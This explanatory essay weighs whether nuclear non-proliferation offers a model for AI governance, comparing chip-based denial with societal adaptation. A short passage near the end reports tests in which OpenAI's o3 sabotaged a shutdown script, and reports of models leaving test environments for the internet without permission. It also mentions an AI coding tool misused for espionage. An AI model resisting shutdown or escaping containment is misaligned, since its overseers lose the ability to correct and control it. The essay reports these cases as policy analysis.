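Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany tried something similar with uranium. In 1970 they agreed to develop centrifuges together, in what became the company Urenco, and to make the main decisions unanimously, so no partner could divert the plants to weapons on its own. But although the three governments kept control of the machines, Abdul Qadeer Khan got his centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor of the project.

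## The case against denial, and adaptation as the alternative

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany kept control of their centrifuges but still lost the designs to Pakistan. Critics of the nuclear model doubt that denial, or keeping a capability from others, can work better for software. Many also think denial would not be worth it even where it worked.

The argument for carrying the nuclear model over to AI has four premises:

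1. A dangerous capability needs a scarce input.
2. Governments can count that input and guard it.
3. The main holders can agree on limits.
4. Keeping others out costs less than the harm it prevents.

Training a frontier model requires a scarce input, but running one copy does not, and governments can count chips in large data centres but not copies of weights. The argument for denial therefore applies better to a state that wants a large fleet of agents than to a criminal who wants one answer. Most of the remaining dispute is about cost and whether states can reach an agreement.

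### How much credit the nuclear regime deserves

People who expect rivals to agree on AI usually point to the nuclear record. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the nuclear regime "remarkably successful" on the grounds that few states have the bomb, nuclear powers have fought no direct wars, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. India and Pakistan, however, fought at Kargil in 1999, and in May 2025 Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan (*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2026). The favourable assessment also counts NATO and American nuclear protection as parts of the regime, so some of the success is due to military alliances.

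A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* gives the treaties less credit. It attributes most of the restraint to pressure from the superpowers, cost and domestic politics, according to the Russian text in Minval and a Romanian account, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*.

| States | What stopped them, according to the essay | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
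| South Korea, Taiwan | American pressure, with security guarantees, market access and a threat to end military support | Leverage over countries that need American chips |
| Libya | Long American and British pressure | Trade blacklists |
| Iraq, Syria | Israeli air strikes | Sabotage of data centres |
| Sweden, Switzerland | Cost | The price of a frontier training run |
| Argentina, Brazil | New democratic governments that preferred regional cooperation | None obvious |
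| South Africa | The end of apartheid, after it had built six warheads | None, since nobody can prove that they have deleted a model |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Nothing | Developers with their own supply of chips |

Iraq is a poor example, because ten years after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme. The other cases count against treaties more than against denial. Washington could stop South Korea and Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons because both depended on it for their defence, and many countries that buy AI chips depend on it too.

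Falling costs are a bigger problem for denial in AI than they were for nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected eight more states to have the bomb by 1973 and thought the cost of getting one might fall by a factor of two to five, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Half of his eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built one. For AI, even the lowest estimates have the necessary computation falling threefold in a single year. A country that finds a frontier model too expensive today, as Sweden found the bomb, may find the same model cheap in three years.

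The essay also argues that luck helped to prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to escort a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Luck could explain why there has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. Even at 2 per cent a year, it would be 19 per cent. The record therefore rules out a very high yearly risk but gives little evidence about whether the arrangements made the risk low.

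### Whether rivals would keep an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that an agreement with China would be worse than none. They think Beijing favours AI arms control because it expects to cheat while American courts and companies obey the rules, and because it is behind in models and chips, so slowing everyone else helps it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which brought no serious consequences, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

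Both reasons have some merit. Washington accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. But the United States also left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, so the rule of law at home does not guarantee that a democracy will stay in an agreement. It is also unclear whether China is eager. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thinks China is close enough to the lead to be reluctant to concede anything.

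Their best-known objection is that arms control for AI is a "category error". They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general industrial capability. In their example, one model could help with a lawyer's brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in a single day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. According to a closing note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this objection and the two authors edited it, which is a reason to judge the claim on its argument rather than on their credentials.

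The argument is sound against a treaty on uses, but the most detailed proposals count chips and cap the size of training runs. Dodge and Hochberg answer that computing time, weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want strict export controls on hardware, on cloud access and on "the chips already in the wild", and to enforce these controls somebody would have to find and count those chips. The American rule of November 2026 sets a ceiling on the computing power that Chinese tenants may receive in a foreign data centre. Dodge and Hochberg therefore object less to counting than to relying on China's consent to it.

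They acknowledge that denial works badly at present, citing a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on key parts of the chip supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. They think good policy could achieve the longer figure. After three years, about 81 per cent of the advantage would remain with a ten-year half-life, and 66 per cent with a five-year one. Either would give governments a good deal of time, although smuggling and better algorithms would reduce it.

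Other sceptics would keep some form of cooperation. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) finds traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. It suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications. The institute's 2026 paper doubts that the treaties of the superpower era can be rebuilt among three nuclear "peers", but sees more room for agreement where AI touches nuclear weapons. An agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, for example, could lower the risk of war, but it would not limit who can train or copy a model.

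### What the analogy is for

Critics mostly object to using the nuclear regime as a template for AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) made this objection as soon as AI executives began to call for an agency like the IAEA. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 English-language works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that researchers also use the comparison in other ways.

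She sorts the works into four areas: how governments handled nuclear technology in its first years, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Across them she finds three uses for the nuclear comparison that don't require AI to resemble the bomb closely. Writers on AI can borrow concepts from nuclear theory, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did when they turned mutual assured destruction into a threat of sabotage. They can draw warnings from nuclear history. They can also cite the radical plans of the 1940s, which governments took seriously, to make ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

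Ord's study of the Manhattan Project supports the critics. He found that Soviet spies got through its security, and he concluded that a laboratory as secret as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas and leave little time for safety work. Mauricio Baker was more hopeful. He compared past nuclear inspections with possible AI ones and thought the problems could be reduced to a size that inspectors have handled before, provided they concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

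Hatz's review can't show that the analogy is sound, because it includes only works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, which leaves out many people who think the comparison useless. She also notes that researchers have moved from the 1940s to the later treaties as AI has advanced, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than they can publish. Her defence works for studying the Baruch Plan to avoid repeating it, but it gives less support to proposals such as Belfield's, which copy the working parts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so need the premises about agreement and cost to be true.

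### The price of keeping others out

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of AI is continuous, so denial achieves less than it does with nuclear weapons. A company without the best chips can still build a model that does most of what the best one does, whereas a state without enough uranium cannot build a bomb.

Denial would also do more harm with AI than with nuclear technology, because AI has many more uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and few other industries need enriched uranium. A limit on AI would affect hospitals, banks and software firms. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might an increase in physics doctorates, and governments do not control degrees the way they control weapons.

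They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others need. Export controls also give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. A government that imposes controls gains a limited time and must decide how to use it. They concede that superintelligence could make AI more like the bomb if its creator gained a lasting advantage, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

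Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that a government trying to keep a given level of AI capability from spreading would have to watch more and more people, because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. MIRI's draft treaty has this problem, since its 16-chip threshold might have to fall below a single H100 within three years. A policy that began with a few data centres would then require monitoring ordinary offices and homes.

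A supporter of denial can answer with the size of the harm. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion by 2024. Suppose that chip controls cost $50 billion a year. They would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic on that scale by

50 billion ÷ 12.5 trillion = 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points. That is a small change to ask of a policy, and the sum leaves out the deaths.

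However, chip controls are weakest against this kind of harm, because getting a dangerous design from a model takes few chips. The uses that need tens of thousands of chips are mostly ordinary work, where a somewhat worse model does nearly as well and denial has the greatest downsides. The exception is competition between states, where a large fleet of agents might break into networks or speed up weapons research. Dodge and Hochberg care about that competition, and they think denial is worth its downsides because it keeps the United States ahead of China. That is enough justification for them, but it gives China no reason to help.

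### Preparing for the capability

Adaptation means preparing society to withstand a capability instead of trying to stop its spread. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to nearly everyone an adaptation buffer. This is the same period as the capability lag, but she treats it as time to prepare. In her version, governments learn of the capability from leading companies' tests and use the months that follow to strengthen whatever it threatens.

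In 2024, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues divided such preparation into measures that discourage harmful use, measures that stop the use from causing harm, and measures that limit the damage afterwards. For a hospital facing ransomware, these would be prosecuting the gangs, fixing security flaws in the hospital's software, and keeping backups and paper procedures so that doctors can continue working.

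Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broader case for resilience in 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think defences belong mainly at the point of attack. A model asked to write a polite email from a bank cannot detect whether the sender is a bank, so mail filters and browsers are a better place to stop phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor also think denial is brittle, because if only a handful of companies have capable models, one theft or failure undoes the policy. Everyone else would then be poorly defended, having assumed the capability was out of reach.

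A government can start adapting without Beijing's agreement, which gives adaptation a practical advantage over any treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, reach a similar conclusion from nuclear history and think governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Much of the spending on adaptation is worthwhile even if the feared attack never comes, since hospitals, for example, need backups anyway. Horowitz and Kahn would add international standards like those for civil aviation. But most countries follow aviation standards because they may otherwise lose the right to land at foreign airports. Someone who downloads a model needs no such permission, so AI standards would bind companies that want customers more than people with a private copy.

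Supporters of denial reply that adaptation takes time, and denial provides that time. Suppose defenders start work when a capability first appears, and harm is possible from the day attackers get it until the day defenders are ready.

| Time defenders need | Months of exposure if the capability spreads after 4 months | Months of exposure if controls delay the spread to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 |
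| 12 months | 8 | 2 |
| 5 years | 56 | 50 |

A six-month delay helps greatly when defenders need a year to prepare, but it is unnecessary when they need three months and makes little difference when they need five years. If defenders start only after the capability has spread, they are exposed for as long as the work takes, and denial has only postponed that exposure. Toner and supporters of export controls therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of the nuclear comparison, also argues for giving the American government "space and time" to deal with the threats.

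### Patching while the capability is restricted

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and browser. The oldest, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The company gave selected defenders access to the model instead of releasing it generally. Dodge and Hochberg comment that this only delayed the offensive capability and did not contain it. The policy makes sense if the delay is long enough for the flaws to be fixed.

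AISI found leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, which would put the end of the buffer between early August and early November. In that time, a person has to confirm that each flaw the model reports is real, the program's makers have to write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else, and the owner of every affected computer has to install it.

Suppose the makers need three months to release a fix, and half of the remaining computers then install it each month. Suppose also that 5 per cent never will, such as old hospital equipment that nobody dares to change. The share still open to attack after t months, for t of 3 or more, is

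u = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^(t − 3).

| Attackers get the capability after | Computers still open to attack |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 53% |
| 7 months | 11% |
| 10 months | 6% |
| 13 months | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds widely. Keeping the model restricted for seven months instead of four protects 42 per cent of computers. Another three months protect only 5 per cent more, and further delay does almost nothing. The last computers need a different remedy, such as disconnecting them from the internet. A government can also speed up the fixes by paying for testers or requiring hospitals to install them within a fixed time, which may be cheaper than a longer delay.

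Defenders have often been slow to install fixes. The WannaCry worm spread two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. A fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Unpatched machines are therefore in more danger once a fix is out, even if no attacker has a model as good as Mythos Preview.

Meanwhile, attackers use the models they can get. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 targets and got into roughly four. Existing defences stopped most of the attacks, but a spy service may be satisfied with four successes when a model does most of the work.

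Denial can also hinder repairs. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, including anyone using it to find and fix flaws. Approved American institutions got it back after two weeks. A maintainer in Germany did not, although American companies run software written all over the world. A restriction meant to give defenders a head start has to distinguish them from attackers, and nationality is a crude way to do that.

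The company largely decides who counts as a defender and whether to release the model. War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The harm from a release comes later and through other people's actions, but one person can still make the decision.

### Harms that nobody can absorb

Patching works because most attacks on computers do limited damage, and victims can restore their files and learn from the failure. A pandemic offers far less chance to limit the damage, recover or learn. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first thoroughly tested vaccine won approval in December. By then the official death toll was about 1.5 million. The vaccine was developed faster than any before it, and the virus was much less deadly than smallpox.

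Denial is most necessary against engineered viruses, and also hardest to sustain. Defences include screening DNA orders, testing sewage for early signs of outbreaks, stockpiling good masks and improving indoor air. Most of these would take years to put in place, as in the five-year row above, where six months of delay removes about a tenth of the exposure. A government would therefore need to hold the capability back for several years, which nobody has yet managed with software. Developers could leave texts on dangerous pathogens out of open models' training data, but someone with the weights and the texts could train the knowledge back in.

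Loss of control over an AI system might also be irreversible, which is the danger MIRI's treaty addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen suddenly, since organisations adopt new technology slowly and can keep people in charge. The evidence so far fits both views. In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported contrived tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in seven when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. The Foreign Affairs essay notes that these incidents have caused no large-scale harm and that their meaning is ambiguous.

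### A shared fear

If societies cannot adapt to some harms, governments need limits that their rivals also keep. The critics say such limits require the kind of fear that followed Hiroshima, which AI has not produced. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, incidents so remote from daily life are unlikely to create lasting political pressure, but the world cannot wait for a catastrophe.

*Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, from the German research centre Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen, calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and in between the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. According to Asterisk, the superpowers formed a tacit partnership when they saw a wave of new nuclear states coming, and negotiations began in earnest in 1965. Benjamin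 Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, say the treaty also had to wait until each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers share a view of what stability in AI would mean.

Supporters of a treaty can take some comfort from this history. Washington and Moscow did not need trust, broad agreement or a perfect precedent to dislike the prospect of 20 nuclear states. The United States and China could likewise come to fear criminals with an engineered virus, or AI agents that nobody controls, without settling whether a chip is like uranium.

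The Biological Weapons Convention shows the limits of a treaty motivated by fear when the material is easy to copy. States signed a complete ban in 1972, although germs multiply and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.
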